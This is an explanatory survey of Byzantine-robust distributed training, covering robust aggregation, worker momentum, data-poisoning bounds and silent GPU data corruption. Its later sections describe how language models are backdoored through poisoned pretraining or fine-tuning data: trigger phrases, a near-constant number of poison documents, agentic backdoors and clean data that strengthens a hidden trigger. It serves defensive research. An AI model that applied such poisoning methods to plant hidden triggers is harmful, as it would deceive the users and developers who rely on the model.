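A shift of 0.2 standard deviations is too small to detect in one update, but over 10,000 steps it adds up to 2,000 standard deviations. Independent noise in one entry adds up to only about 100 over the same period, because it grows with the square root of the number of steps. The server therefore has plenty of evidence against a Byzantine worker, but only if it keeps track of what each worker sends over time.

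Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that a server without such a record can't converge in general. Their theorem covers every method whose result would stay the same if someone reshuffled the workers' names at each step. This includes SGD with the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median or Krum. Let δ be the fraction of Byzantine workers and μ the curvature of the loss. For any such method there is a problem on which the final loss exceeds the minimum by at least a constant times

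δσ²/μ

no matter how long training lasts. The proof requires enough Byzantine workers, a number that grows slowly with the length of the run.

Two situations with 100 workers show how this can happen. In both, the loss is a simple quadratic with curvature 1:

| | Ten workers are Byzantine | Every worker is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum of the loss | x = 0 | x = 0.1 |
| Honest workers send | x | x with probability 90%, x − 1 with probability 10% |
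| Byzantine workers send | x − 1 | – |
| The server receives | 90 copies of x, 10 copies of x − 1 | about 90 copies of x, about 10 copies of x − 1 |

The number of copies varies from step to step in the right-hand case, but a few extra Byzantine workers could imitate that variation. A server that uses only the current list can't determine whether the correct target is 0 or 0.1. If it settles at 0.05, it is wrong in both cases, and more steps do not correct the error.

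The formula follows from the same construction. If a fraction δ of the updates differs from the rest by σ/√δ, the variance is about σ² and the average shifts by σ√δ, so the two possible minima are σ√δ/μ apart. Halfway between them, the loss is δσ²/(8μ) above the minimum in either case.

A record of which workers sent what makes the two cases easy to distinguish. The same ten workers send x − 1 at every step on the left, while a different group sends it each time on the right.

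This works only if the Byzantine workers stay the same. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if a different group can be Byzantine at each step, their lower limit applies to every method, with or without memory. Chen, Su and Xu's model allows such changes, and in the *Fall of Empires* experiments a new random group attacked at every step. A defective chip stays in the same machine, but a hostile participant might return under another name. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance.

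### Worker momentum

The server doesn't have to keep the record itself. With worker momentum, each honest worker sends a running average of its own gradients instead of the latest one:

mᵢ ← β · mᵢ + (1 − β) · gᵢ

The latest gradient has a weight of 1 − β, the one before it (1 − β)β, the one before that (1 − β)β², and so on. If the noise is independent from step to step, its variance in mᵢ is σ² times the sum of the squares of these weights. After many steps, that is

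σ² · (1 − β)² / (1 − β²) = σ² · (1 − β) / (1 + β)

| β | Standard deviation of the noise in mᵢ |
|---|---|
| 0 | σ |
| 0.9 | 0.23σ |
| 0.99 | 0.07σ |
| 0.999 | 0.02σ |

Averaging doesn't shrink a constant shift, because the weights add up to 1. A worker that shifts its numbers by σ is hard to spot among single gradients, but among running averages with β = 0.99 it is 14 standard deviations from the mean. A Byzantine worker can send any values instead of a true running average, but to stay hidden it now has to keep its shift to about 0.07σ.

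In the example with 100 workers and β = 0.99, the honest vectors on the right all end up near x − 0.1, with a spread of about 0.02. On the left, 90 workers still send x. The median is now close to the true gradient in both cases.

The averaging has to come before the robust rule. If the server took the median of single gradients and then averaged the medians over time, each median would contain the same bias, and averaging would not remove it.

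Worker momentum also has a drawback, since it includes gradients computed at earlier values of x. With β = 0.99, it covers roughly the last 100 steps. Farhadkhani and colleagues found in their proof that a larger β brings the honest workers' vectors closer together but can also move their average away from the current gradient. Both groups therefore link β to the learning rate, so that workers average over a longer period only if x moves slowly.

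Worker momentum also needs more storage. In ordinary training, all workers apply the same step, so they can share one momentum vector and each store a slice of it. With worker momentum, each worker has to store a full vector of its own. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is 140 gigabytes per worker, compared with 140 megabytes if 1,000 workers shared one vector.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that with worker momentum and a suitable rule, the error no longer has a floor. Ignoring constants, the average squared length of the gradient over T steps is at most

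√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + δ) )

which approaches zero as T grows. The price is a longer run. With 256 workers and no attackers, the term in the second bracket is 0.004, and with 10% Byzantine workers it is 0.104. To reach the same bound, training would need about 27 times as many steps. Adding workers hardly helps, because δ stays the same.

The rule they propose is centred clipping. It resembles clipping each update before averaging, but it limits the update's distance from the previous step's result instead of its length. If v is that result and τ the limit, the server computes

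v + (1/n) · Σ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖)

The proof covers cases where at most 10% of workers are Byzantine. Farhadkhani and colleagues object that it also requires knowing how noisy the gradients are. Their own theorem holds whenever fewer than half the workers are Byzantine, and it applies to six existing aggregation rules, including the trimmed mean, the geometric median and both forms of median.

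Their experiments in 2022 tested how much each part contributes. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, and on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing with 15. The attacks included those of Baruch and colleagues and of Xie and colleagues. They ran each of 1,512 combinations of rule, attack, number of Byzantine workers and β five times. With five Byzantine workers and β = 0.99, training with any rule that satisfied their definition of robustness reached about the same accuracy as training without an attack. With β = 0, some attacks did serious damage, particularly the one from *A Little Is Enough*.

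Momentum alone was not enough either. On CIFAR-10, a rule that averages only the shortest updates did equally badly with and without momentum. With momentum at β = 0.99, centred clipping withstood the subtle attack much better but did far worse against workers that trained on wrong labels.

### When honest workers hold different data

All of this assumes that the honest workers draw their examples from the same data, so that their gradients differ only by chance. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that a median can do badly even then. They divided pictures of handwritten digits randomly among 16 workers, each of which used one picture per step. Half of the pictures showed the most common digit, a quarter the second most common, and so on. No worker was Byzantine, but networks trained with the median or the geometric median never exceeded 75% accuracy, the share of pictures showing the two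 most common digits. At almost every step, the updates from the other eight digits were a small minority, and both rules treated them as outliers.

Larger batches or momentum would reduce this problem, since every worker eventually samples the rare digits. But if one worker holds all the pictures of a rare digit, its gradient differs from the others' at every step, and averaging over time doesn't remove the difference.

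Suppose five workers train a model with one parameter, x. Four have data that x = 0 fits best, and the fifth reports gradients that point to x = 10. If the fifth worker is honest but has unusual data, and all five losses have equal curvature, the average loss is lowest at x = 2. If it is lying about its data, the right answer is x = 0. It sends exactly the same vectors in both cases, so the server can't use the current updates or the history of the run to tell which case it is in, and if it stops at x = 1, it is off by 1 in either case.

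El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, turn this into a general limit. Let n − f participants send a vector of length Δ, and let the other f send the same vector reversed. The honest ones could be the first n − f participants, or they could be the last n − f, a group that includes all the reversed vectors. The averages of these two groups are 2fΔ/(n − f) apart. Whatever the server returns, it must be at least half that distance from one of them:

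error ≥ fΔ / (n − f)

The argument resembles the one that sets the lower limit for resilient averaging but has different consequences. Δ shrinks as workers average more gradients if the vectors differ because of noise, but stays the same if they differ because of the data.

The limit carries over to whole training runs. Bolatov and colleagues measure heterogeneity by ζ, the typical distance between one honest worker's expected gradient and the average of all of them. Their guarantee for the length of the gradient after K steps is a term that shrinks like 1/K^(1/4), plus

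4κζ

where κ measures the quality of the aggregation rule. If κ is 0.5, for example, the theorem guarantees nothing below 2ζ, however long the run. Malinovsky and colleagues have a similar term in their bound. They point to a 2022 paper by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, which showed that some error of this kind is unavoidable in general, although the exact constant may be improvable.

### Bucketing and mixing

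A server can still reduce the differences between the vectors before it applies a robust rule. Two common methods do this by averaging some of the vectors.

In bucketing, which comes from the same 2022 paper, the server puts the workers into small random groups, averages the updates in each group, and applies the robust rule to the group averages. Suppose nine honest workers hold different data, and six of them send −1 while three send 5. As in the earlier example with −1, −1 and 5, the average is 1 but the median is −1. If the server divides the workers into three groups of three and takes the median of the group averages, 81 of the 84 possible arrangements give 1. The other three give −1, because all the workers with a 5 land in the same group.

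The drawback of any averaging within groups is that one Byzantine worker spoils its whole group. Suppose the server divides 25 workers into 12 pairs and one single. Five Byzantine workers can spoil at most five of the 13 groups, still a minority. Eight Byzantine workers, less than a third of the total, spoil 6.9 groups on average, which is more than half. Larger groups make the honest averages more alike, but then fewer Byzantine workers are needed to spoil most of the groups.

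Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Bolatov and colleagues take from a 2023 paper by Allouah and colleagues, keeps all n vectors. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including the update itself. In the earlier example with 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −9.2, each honest update becomes 1.05, the exact honest average. The Byzantine update becomes −1.55 because it is averaged with the three closest honest updates. The median of the five new values is 1.05.

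Neither method can identify the fifth worker in the example with x = 0 and x = 10. They bring the result closer to the limit but do not remove it. Mixing also relies on distances, so it can still replace an unusual honest update with an average of more typical ones.

### Can a large model be secure?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues apply the limit to large AI models and argue in three steps that such models can't be both highly accurate and secure.

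First, these models need more text than anyone has verified. They estimate that English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words and that all books together, many of them unreliable, have about 10 trillion. A billion people who each write a page a day would produce 100 times as many words as all those books in a decade. Social media conversations made up about half of the training data for Google's PaLM, and Wikipedia only 4%.

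Second, the people who write this text disagree. They would finish the sentence "the greatest of all time tennis player is" with different names, and none of them would be lying. A malicious author can go unnoticed among them, as the fifth worker did.

Third, the models are very large. If the length of the vectors grows with √d, so does the smallest possible error. El-Mhamdi and colleagues calculate that, with 10¹² parameters and one malicious user in 1,000, the squared error can't be guaranteed to be less than about a million.

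That number corresponds to an error of length 1,000 in vectors of length up to a million, or only 0.1%. The error matters if the true gradient is equally short, which can happen late in training or when honest users' gradients largely cancel. The fraction of malicious users and the amount of disagreement determine the relative error, and a larger model alone doesn't increase it.

A company that trains a model in its own data centre can also answer the second step. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that training can be secure if most participants are honest and each has enough data from the same source. An operator who holds all the data can meet the data condition by shuffling the examples and giving each worker a random share. In the example with five workers, every worker's data would then fit best at about x = 2, and a worker that kept pointing to x = 10 would stand out. Honest workers would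 differ only by sampling noise, so ζ would be zero and the permanent error would disappear. Momentum could then reduce that noise.

Shuffling also helps because each worker can use many examples. For a gradient with d entries, the average over m examples typically differs from its expected value by σ√(d/m), where σ is the standard deviation of one entry for one example. A worker in a data centre can process thousands of sequences per step, so its average can be much less noisy than one computed from the data of a single user, who may have written only a few pages.

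Shuffling the data among workers is a workable answer to faulty or hostile machines, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who plant malicious pages in the training data. Shuffling sends a planted page to an honest worker, and the server can't detect it by comparing workers. If the participants keep their data private, as hospitals might, nobody can shuffle it at all.

### Combining momentum, robust rules and bounded steps

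In 2026, Bolatov and colleagues combined the separate remedies by adding worker momentum and nearest-neighbour mixing to their robust rule and fixed-length steps. They tested this on handwritten digits with 20 workers, three of them Byzantine, where each worker had only a few of the ten digits. Across several attacks and rules, it was more robust than the same method without the fixed step length. They also trained a small language model that predicts text one character at a time.

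In Malinovsky and colleagues' Byzantine-Robust Muon, honest workers also send their momentum. The server uses a robust rule to combine what it receives, then orthogonalises the result, as Muon does. In the main tests, the rule was an approximate geometric median of pairs. Twenty-five workers, usually five of them Byzantine, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, and the mix of classes varied greatly between workers.

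The larger classifier, with 11 million parameters, reached 88.0% accuracy without an attack and 74.0% under the strongest attack in that comparison. Some classes lost much more accuracy than the average, with the worst class falling from 72.4% to 25.1%. The best of the other optimisers, which used only the signs of the combined momentum, reached 41.3% overall under the same attack.

In a separate test with eight Byzantine workers, accuracy was 69.1% when the workers' data differed greatly, 86.9% when they differed moderately and 90.1% when they were nearly alike. Eight is also the number at which random pairing corrupts more than half of the groups on average, so bucketing may partly explain the low accuracy when the data differed greatly.

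More momentum was not always better. Under the strongest attack, accuracy varied with β as follows:

| β | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73.4 |
| 0.7 | 82.7 |
| 0.9 | 74.0 |
| 0.97 | 51.0 |

Farhadkhani and colleagues obtained good results with β = 0.99. Their runs on CIFAR-10 lasted 2,500 steps, while these lasted only 500, which leaves less time to make up for outdated gradients. The workers' data and the attacks also differed, so the two experiments don't establish a single best value of β.

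Whether the geometric median outperformed the ordinary average of the pairs depended on the attack. Against the milder attacks, the average did at least as well in all 12 comparisons, much as in *A Little Is Enough*. Malinovsky and colleagues then let the attacker test four forged updates against the geometric median before choosing one. This attack cut accuracy from 88.7% to 10.0% with the average, no better than guessing among ten classes, and from 88.1% to 36.5% with the geometric median.

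They also trained a language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with seven honest workers and two Byzantine workers. When the Byzantine workers sent an enlarged, reversed copy of the honest average, perplexity per byte rose from 1.875 to 1.876 with Muon, from 2.268 to 2.315 with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and from 5.0 to 8.0 with plain SGD. The AdamW version did not use worker momentum, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Muon's step.

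This model has 38.15 million parameters. Among the language models of known size in these experiments, it is the largest that workers trained in full. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, is about 40 times as large, and GPT-3 is about 4,600 times as large. Malinovsky and colleagues say their experiments check the mechanism on simulated workers and do not guarantee security in real use.

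Researchers have tested defences on larger language models, but without training all of the parameters. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from already trained models in the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 families, the smallest of which have about half a billion and one billion parameters. The participants leave those parameters unchanged and train small added matrices and some other small components to classify news articles and questions. A neural network on the server compares the participants' updates with each other and with earlier versions of the model, and gives less weight to updates that don't fit. Accuracy was 1.21% higher than with existing defences. A Byzantine participant can corrupt only the parts being trained, whereas in pretraining, where all the parameters are trained, it could corrupt any of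 them.

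## Corrupted data compared with corrupted gradients

Each worker's update is itself an average of the gradients of the examples in its share of the batch. If an attacker controls only examples, the lemma about averages holds only if every vector is the gradient of some example that the training program accepts.

### Which gradients an example can have

With squared-error loss and no limits on the data, an attacker can find an example whose gradient is any chosen vector. In the one-parameter model from the beginning, three examples had gradients of −16, −4 and −10 at x = 1, so their average was −10. Adding a fourth example with input 1 and output −24, which has a gradient of 2 · (1 + 24) · 1 = 50, changes the average to 5. The attacker can produce any other average by choosing a different output for the fourth example.

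Logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no questions, is more restrictive. It computes the probability p of a "yes" from the scalar product of the parameters x and the input z. With y = 1 for "yes" and y = 0 for "no", the gradient is

(p − y) · z

The first factor, p − y, is always between −1 and 1, so a long gradient requires a long input. If inputs can be any length, gradients can too, but only in some directions. At x = 1 in a one-parameter model, an input of 20 labelled "no" has a gradient of almost 20, but no example has a gradient below about −0.28. The model already classifies the large inputs that would raise x correctly and with near certainty, so their p − y is almost zero. One example can therefore lower x by any amount in a single step but can hardly raise it.

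Real data usually have limits. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, for example, which limits the norm of the input vector. If the largest permitted norm is R, one example in a batch of m contributes at most R/m to the average gradient in logistic regression, much as if the server had clipped each update before averaging. A language model reads sequences of limited length from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of possible inputs is huge but finite, and at any given x one of them has the largest gradient.

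An attacker who can change only the labels has even less freedom. In logistic regression, changing a label from "yes" to "no" changes the gradient by exactly z, the example's feature vector. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar limit for logistic regression with more than two classes, and gives the example of a spam filter whose users deliberately mislabel emails. When the workers' data differ enough, the ordinary average has a better error guarantee than leading robust rules, because wrong labels can move the average only a limited distance, while a robust rule may reject honest workers with unusual data.

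### When false data can match false gradients

Limits on a single gradient matter less over a whole run, because an attacker can plant many examples. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) studies a system in which each user trains a personal model and a penalty keeps these models close to a shared one. The paper assumes that the losses are convex, so any local minimum is a global one, and that users who supply enough data get a personal model that fits it. Under these assumptions, a user who can steer the shared model to a target with false gradients that converge over time can also bring it as close to that target as they like with false data.

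In the proof, the false gradients approach a constant vector. The attacker could have produced nearly the same vector by pretending to have a particular fixed personal model. By the second assumption, the training program will learn that model if given enough data generated from it. With convex losses, training ends where the gradients balance, regardless of the path it takes.

The theorem doesn't limit how much false data the attacker needs. For linear regression, one example is enough, but its input has to grow in proportion to the number of users, N, and its output in proportion to N², so a simple check for outliers could catch it. About N² examples of ordinary size would have the same effect. In a test on handwritten digits, 2,000 false examples made the shared model label each digit as the next one, despite 60,000 from ten honest users. The false examples included impossible pixel values.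 The attack worked equally well with valid pixel values but needed far more examples.

The theorem does not cover deep networks. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing what the network computes, so no amount of data can determine a unique x. The theorem can still apply to the last layer if the other layers stay fixed.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, extend the comparison to some non-convex losses. They prove that f workers with entirely false data can keep the final loss above its minimum by an amount of order

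(f/n) · ζ²/μ

where ζ is again the heterogeneity of the honest workers and μ roughly measures the curvature. Worker momentum combined with the trimmed mean limits the excess to the same order even when the f workers are Byzantine. Apart from constant factors, a defender who prepares for false gradients therefore gets no worse a final loss than the best possible defence against false data.

If b of the m examples on every worker are also poisoned, the excess grows by a term of order (b/m) · σ²/μ, where σ is the spread of the gradients within one worker's data. The same number of poisoned examples does more harm when they fill whole workers than when they are scattered across all of them, provided that the workers' data differ greatly. Shuffling the examples in a data centre makes ζ zero but scatters the poisoned ones over every worker. Only the second term then applies, with a larger σ because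 each worker's data are more varied.

### Where a Byzantine worker does more harm

These results concern how well the model fits the honest workers' data. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) study how well it does on new data and find a gap between corrupted data and corrupted gradients. They measure uniform stability, the most that replacing one honest training example can change the loss on any example. If that change is small, the model can't have relied on peculiarities of its training set, so its loss on new data is close to its loss on the training data.

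The server in their analysis averages the n − f updates that agree best with each other. For convex losses, misbehaving workers worsen stability by these amounts, ignoring constant factors:

| Number of misbehaving workers, f | Byzantine workers | Workers with false data |
|---|---|---|
| Below n/3 | at most √(f/(n − f)) | f/(n − f) |
| From n/3 up to a fixed margin below n/2 | √(f/(n − f)) | f/(n − f) |
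| Close to n/2 | at least √(f/(n − 2f)) | f/(n − f) |

With 15 workers, seven of them misbehaving, the formulas give 0.9 for false data and 2.6 for Byzantine workers.

Byzantine workers do more damage than corrupted data because they can react to what they observe. Suppose five of ten honest workers send 1 and the other five send −1, so the honest average is 0. Five Byzantine workers all send 2. The server averages the ten updates that agree best, which are the 2s and the 1s, and returns 1.5. If a single honest training example changes, the Byzantine workers see slightly different updates and send an enormous number instead. The server excludes them and returns a value near 0. Over many steps, changing that one example makes the two training runs end far apart.

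Workers with false data can't switch like this. They choose their data before training starts and then compute gradients correctly, so their updates change only when x does. The loss function also limits how long the updates can be. False data can still change which updates the server averages when the choice is close. One changed example can then replace up to f of the n − f updates in the average, which is where f/(n − f) comes from.

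Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) found no such gap because they measured how far an attack can distort the training steps, and in the worst case corrupted data can distort them as much as corrupted gradients can. They also assumed that honest workers draw new examples at every step, while Boudou and colleagues consider a fixed training set.

They also simulated 15 workers on a simple problem built for the proof. For every f from 1 to 7, the Byzantine attack caused a larger gap between performance on training data and on new data than the worst false data did. When f is below n/3, they have not proved that the two attacks' effects differ by more than a constant factor. They suggest requiring cryptographic proof that each update comes from data the worker committed to in advance. This would limit a Byzantine worker to poisoning its data, but it couldn't show that the data are genuine.

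### Turning malicious gradients into pictures

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested whether false data can ruin a deep network. They used gradient inversion, a technique for reconstructing private training pictures from their gradients, but started from a malicious gradient and searched for pictures whose gradients came close to it. An exact match may not exist, because a CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 numbers and the network has many more parameters.

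The experiments used four training runs of a small image classifier in each setting. With plain SGD and ordinary averaging, poisoning 1% of each batch with pictures that had valid pixel values made three of the four runs diverge, leaving the classifier no better than guessing. A version of Multi-Krum set to tolerate 10% corruption also failed when 5% of the pictures were poisoned.

With Adam, the corrupted pictures only slowed training. Even when the most damaging kind made up 20% of the batch, it lowered the best validation accuracy from 67.1% to about 61%, whereas malicious gradients sent directly reduced the same network to chance accuracy at 1%. The pictures did less harm when each had to resemble a real photograph.

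The attacker in this experiment knew the current parameters and made new pictures at every step. Such an attacker is much closer to a Byzantine worker who has to submit pictures than to someone who plants a web page months before training. The result shows that valid data can imitate a destructive gradient, but it doesn't show that a fixed set of pictures making up 1% of the data would have the same effect.

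### A few hundred documents

A backdoor is a more realistic goal for someone who plants web pages. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents this takes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models got more text, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. Into the training data they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

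The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but it worked with 250 at every model size, and the models wrote normally when the trigger was absent. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest models, which had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data, even as the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

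Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, a harmful action by a model that operates a computer. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with at most 0.1% of the text poisoned, and the backdoor survived several later stages of clean training. But when they reduced the poison from about 500,000 documents to 2,500, the share of test prompts on which a rare trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts fell from 20% to 1.4%, in one run at each level. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough only for simple behaviours.

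### Why a fraction is the wrong measure for a backdoor

Bounds that depend on f/n or b/m describe cases where honest and corrupted gradients push the same parameters in different directions, so more honest data weakens the effect of the corrupted gradients. With a rare trigger, honest gradients may barely oppose the corrupted ones, because clean examples don't contain the trigger.

Suppose a model adds a parameter x₂ to its output whenever the trigger is present. Every example without the trigger has a gradient of zero for x₂. If each poisoned example closes 1% of the remaining gap between x₂ and the value the attacker wants, 100 examples close 63% of the original gap and 300 close 95%, whether there are a million clean examples or a billion. Real networks use the same parameters for many purposes, so training on clean examples can interfere with the backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that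 further clean training slowly weakened a different backdoor, which switched the model's language.

A backdoor can work even when a bound on the average loss holds, because the bound limits the loss on honest data, where the trigger almost never occurs. If the formula with b/m applied to the model with 13 billion parameters, it would permit an excess loss of about 0.0000016 · σ²/μ. A server could try to discard unusual examples, but it would also lose rare genuine ones, as the median did with the less common digits.

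The training loss doesn't reveal the backdoor either. The model is trained to predict its training text, so learning the backdoor lowers the loss. Even if the loss on the poisoned tokens fell by 10, the average over all tokens would fall by only 0.000016, far less than the usual variation between batches. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) found in 161 fine-tuning runs that the number of poisoned examples mattered, not their share. Four of the runs had nearly identical final losses, but their backdoors worked between 23% and 99.7% of the time.

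Ordinary tests can miss the backdoor for the same reason. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed an 8-billion-parameter language model to answer everything in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, but every request for one included the name Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers also tested a mixture with 100,000 added lists, written without the instruction for requests that didn't mention Michael. This reduced the poisoned share of the data from 100% to less than 5%, but the model now answered in German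 on 72% of the test questions that included the name and on none of the others.

The extra training steps don't explain the change, because training for equally long on the poisoned lists alone had no effect. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all or none were. The effect also required a minimum number of poisoned lists, about 500 when there were 100,000 clean ones.

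Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model has to work out which feature of the request goes with German. In the poisoned data, the name and the task of continuing a list always occur together, and the model attributes German mostly to the task. Clean lists show that the task alone doesn't call for German, which leaves the name. In their simplified regression model, the share of the behaviour that carries over to ordinary questions containing the name is

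1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

*n_p* and *n_c* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The training program's bias toward small changes acts like adding examples without German, *a* of them for the task and *c* for the name. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the result is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. Adding unrelated clean data (*q* = 0) doesn't raise the result.

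A small image classifier behaved similarly. The researchers put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The patch then made the classifier mistake 9.8% of other digits for a 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. Someone who tests a suspicious data set by training on it alone could therefore find it harmless and then create the backdoor by mixing it with good data.

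These experiments used small models and did not cover pretraining. The optimiser also mattered. When the researchers repeated the German experiment on another model with plain SGD instead of AdamW, the backdoor never appeared. By contrast, the poisoned pictures of Bouaziz and colleagues ruined training with plain SGD but not with Adam.

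## Faulty chips inside a trusted cluster

A company that trains a model in its own data centre controls every machine and program, so it may have no hostile workers. But silent data corruption in a few of its thousands of chips can still put a bad vector into the average.

### From a wrong product to a wrong step

Suppose a weak circuit in one worker's GPU flips a bit while the worker computes its gradient. Large models usually train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. One bit stores the sign, eight store the exponent, which sets the order of magnitude, and seven store the remaining digits. If the correct value is 0.01, flipping the lowest bit changes it by less than 1%. Flipping the third-lowest exponent bit turns it into 0.16, and flipping the highest turns it into about 3.4 × 10³⁶.

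The worker sends whichever number it has, and the all-reduce adds it to the others. With 256 workers, these three errors move that entry of the average by about 0.0000002, 0.0006 and 10³⁴. The first two are harmless, but the third is as bad as anything an attacker could send.

Memory chips store extra bits that let them correct most of their own errors. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, point out that these bits don't protect against mistakes in arithmetic. Comparing the workers' copies of the model won't reveal an error that occurred before the gradients were averaged, because all the workers apply the same wrong step and their copies still match.

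### How often it happens

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two early reports. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. Google's engineers wrote in *Gemini* (2023), their report on the first Gemini models, that they expected such events to affect training every week or two.

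Later counts include errors that did not interrupt training. The Chinese technology company ByteDance ran a detector called AEGIS on its own training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detector found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of them showed up as training failures, such as an unexpected NaN. If all 18 are counted, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. That rate is close to the older figures, but most of ByteDance's incidents would have gone unnoticed without the detector.

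Thirteen of the 18 incidents occurred in the first half of the deployment, before engineers had removed most of the bad GPUs. But new faults keep appearing. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25% of confirmed cases at ByteDance surfaced in tests before deployment and 40% about a year after it. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use slowly changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Once a GPU starts making such errors, it usually makes them increasingly often.

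Testing GPUs in advance misses many of these faults because they are intermittent and depend on the data. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication that failed only when the inputs were in certain ranges. The correct result in their test was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU sometimes returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. On the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the share of repetitions that gave a wrong result ranged from one in 100 million to 100%.

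Lei and colleagues also ran the vendor's diagnostic tests, which take hours, on eight machines that had already produced silent errors. The tests caught two, while AEGIS caught all eight with ten training runs on each machine. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the vendor's tests, because stress tests had already kept GPUs with more obvious faults out of the cluster. In an earlier study, the vendor's tests had a success rate of about 70%.

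### Training on defective machines

Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 defective machines that a cloud provider had withheld from service to find out what real faults do to a model. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, using the same data and order of instructions. Healthy machines produced results that were identical to the last bit, so any difference within a pair came from a fault.

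In one experiment, researchers copied the healthy machine's parameters to the defective one after every step, which isolated the error in each gradient. The largest error was 5.1% of the true gradient's length, and on 12 of the 15 machines the error stayed below 2%. A single machine computed the whole gradient in this experiment. As one of 256 workers, the worst machine would have changed the average by only about 0.02%. A robust aggregation rule would have little chance of detecting it, because honest workers' gradients usually differ by far more than 5% just from being computed on different examples.

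When the researchers stopped copying the parameters, the two models drifted apart, even though their loss curves looked identical. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, and then its model quickly moved away from the healthy one. Most of the models drifted at similar speeds, although some machines made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the fault only triggers the drift, which is driven by the shape of the loss. Similarly, a single disturbance sent Kwok and colleagues' image classifiers to different minima.

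Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on six sets of questions, and most defective machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. These models' answers differed from the healthy model's no more than if the training data had been reshuffled. But on one set, the loss spiked on several machines. Most of these runs recovered, but in one the spike came near the end, and the final model got 0% of the test questions right, compared with 90.8% on the healthy machine.

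The experiments may understate the problem. They were short, and each run used only one machine. Pausing to compare intermediate results also reduced the load on the chips, which made errors rarer.

### Which errors matter

Defective chips are rare and unpredictable, so other researchers simulate the faults. In each training step, the model computes its output layer by layer (the forward pass), then works back through the layers to compute the gradient (the backward pass).

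Altenbernd and colleagues flipped chosen bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications while training language models on a single GPU. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect. Errors in the backward pass did much more damage than errors in the forward pass, and some raised the gradient norm from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹.

Gradient clipping contained most of these errors, but an infinite norm made the scaling factor c/‖g‖ zero, which zeroed the whole gradient. The norm can be infinite even when every entry is finite, because the squares of large entries overflow. In a data-parallel run, one worker's error would discard the other workers' gradients for that step, and the optimiser would update the model using only its old momentum.

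The damage depended strongly on how often the faults occurred. In one test, the loss after 1,000 steps was 4.30 both without faults and with a fault in one step out of 1,000. It was 4.33 with a fault in one step out of 100, 4.77 with one in ten, and 7.38 with a fault in every step.

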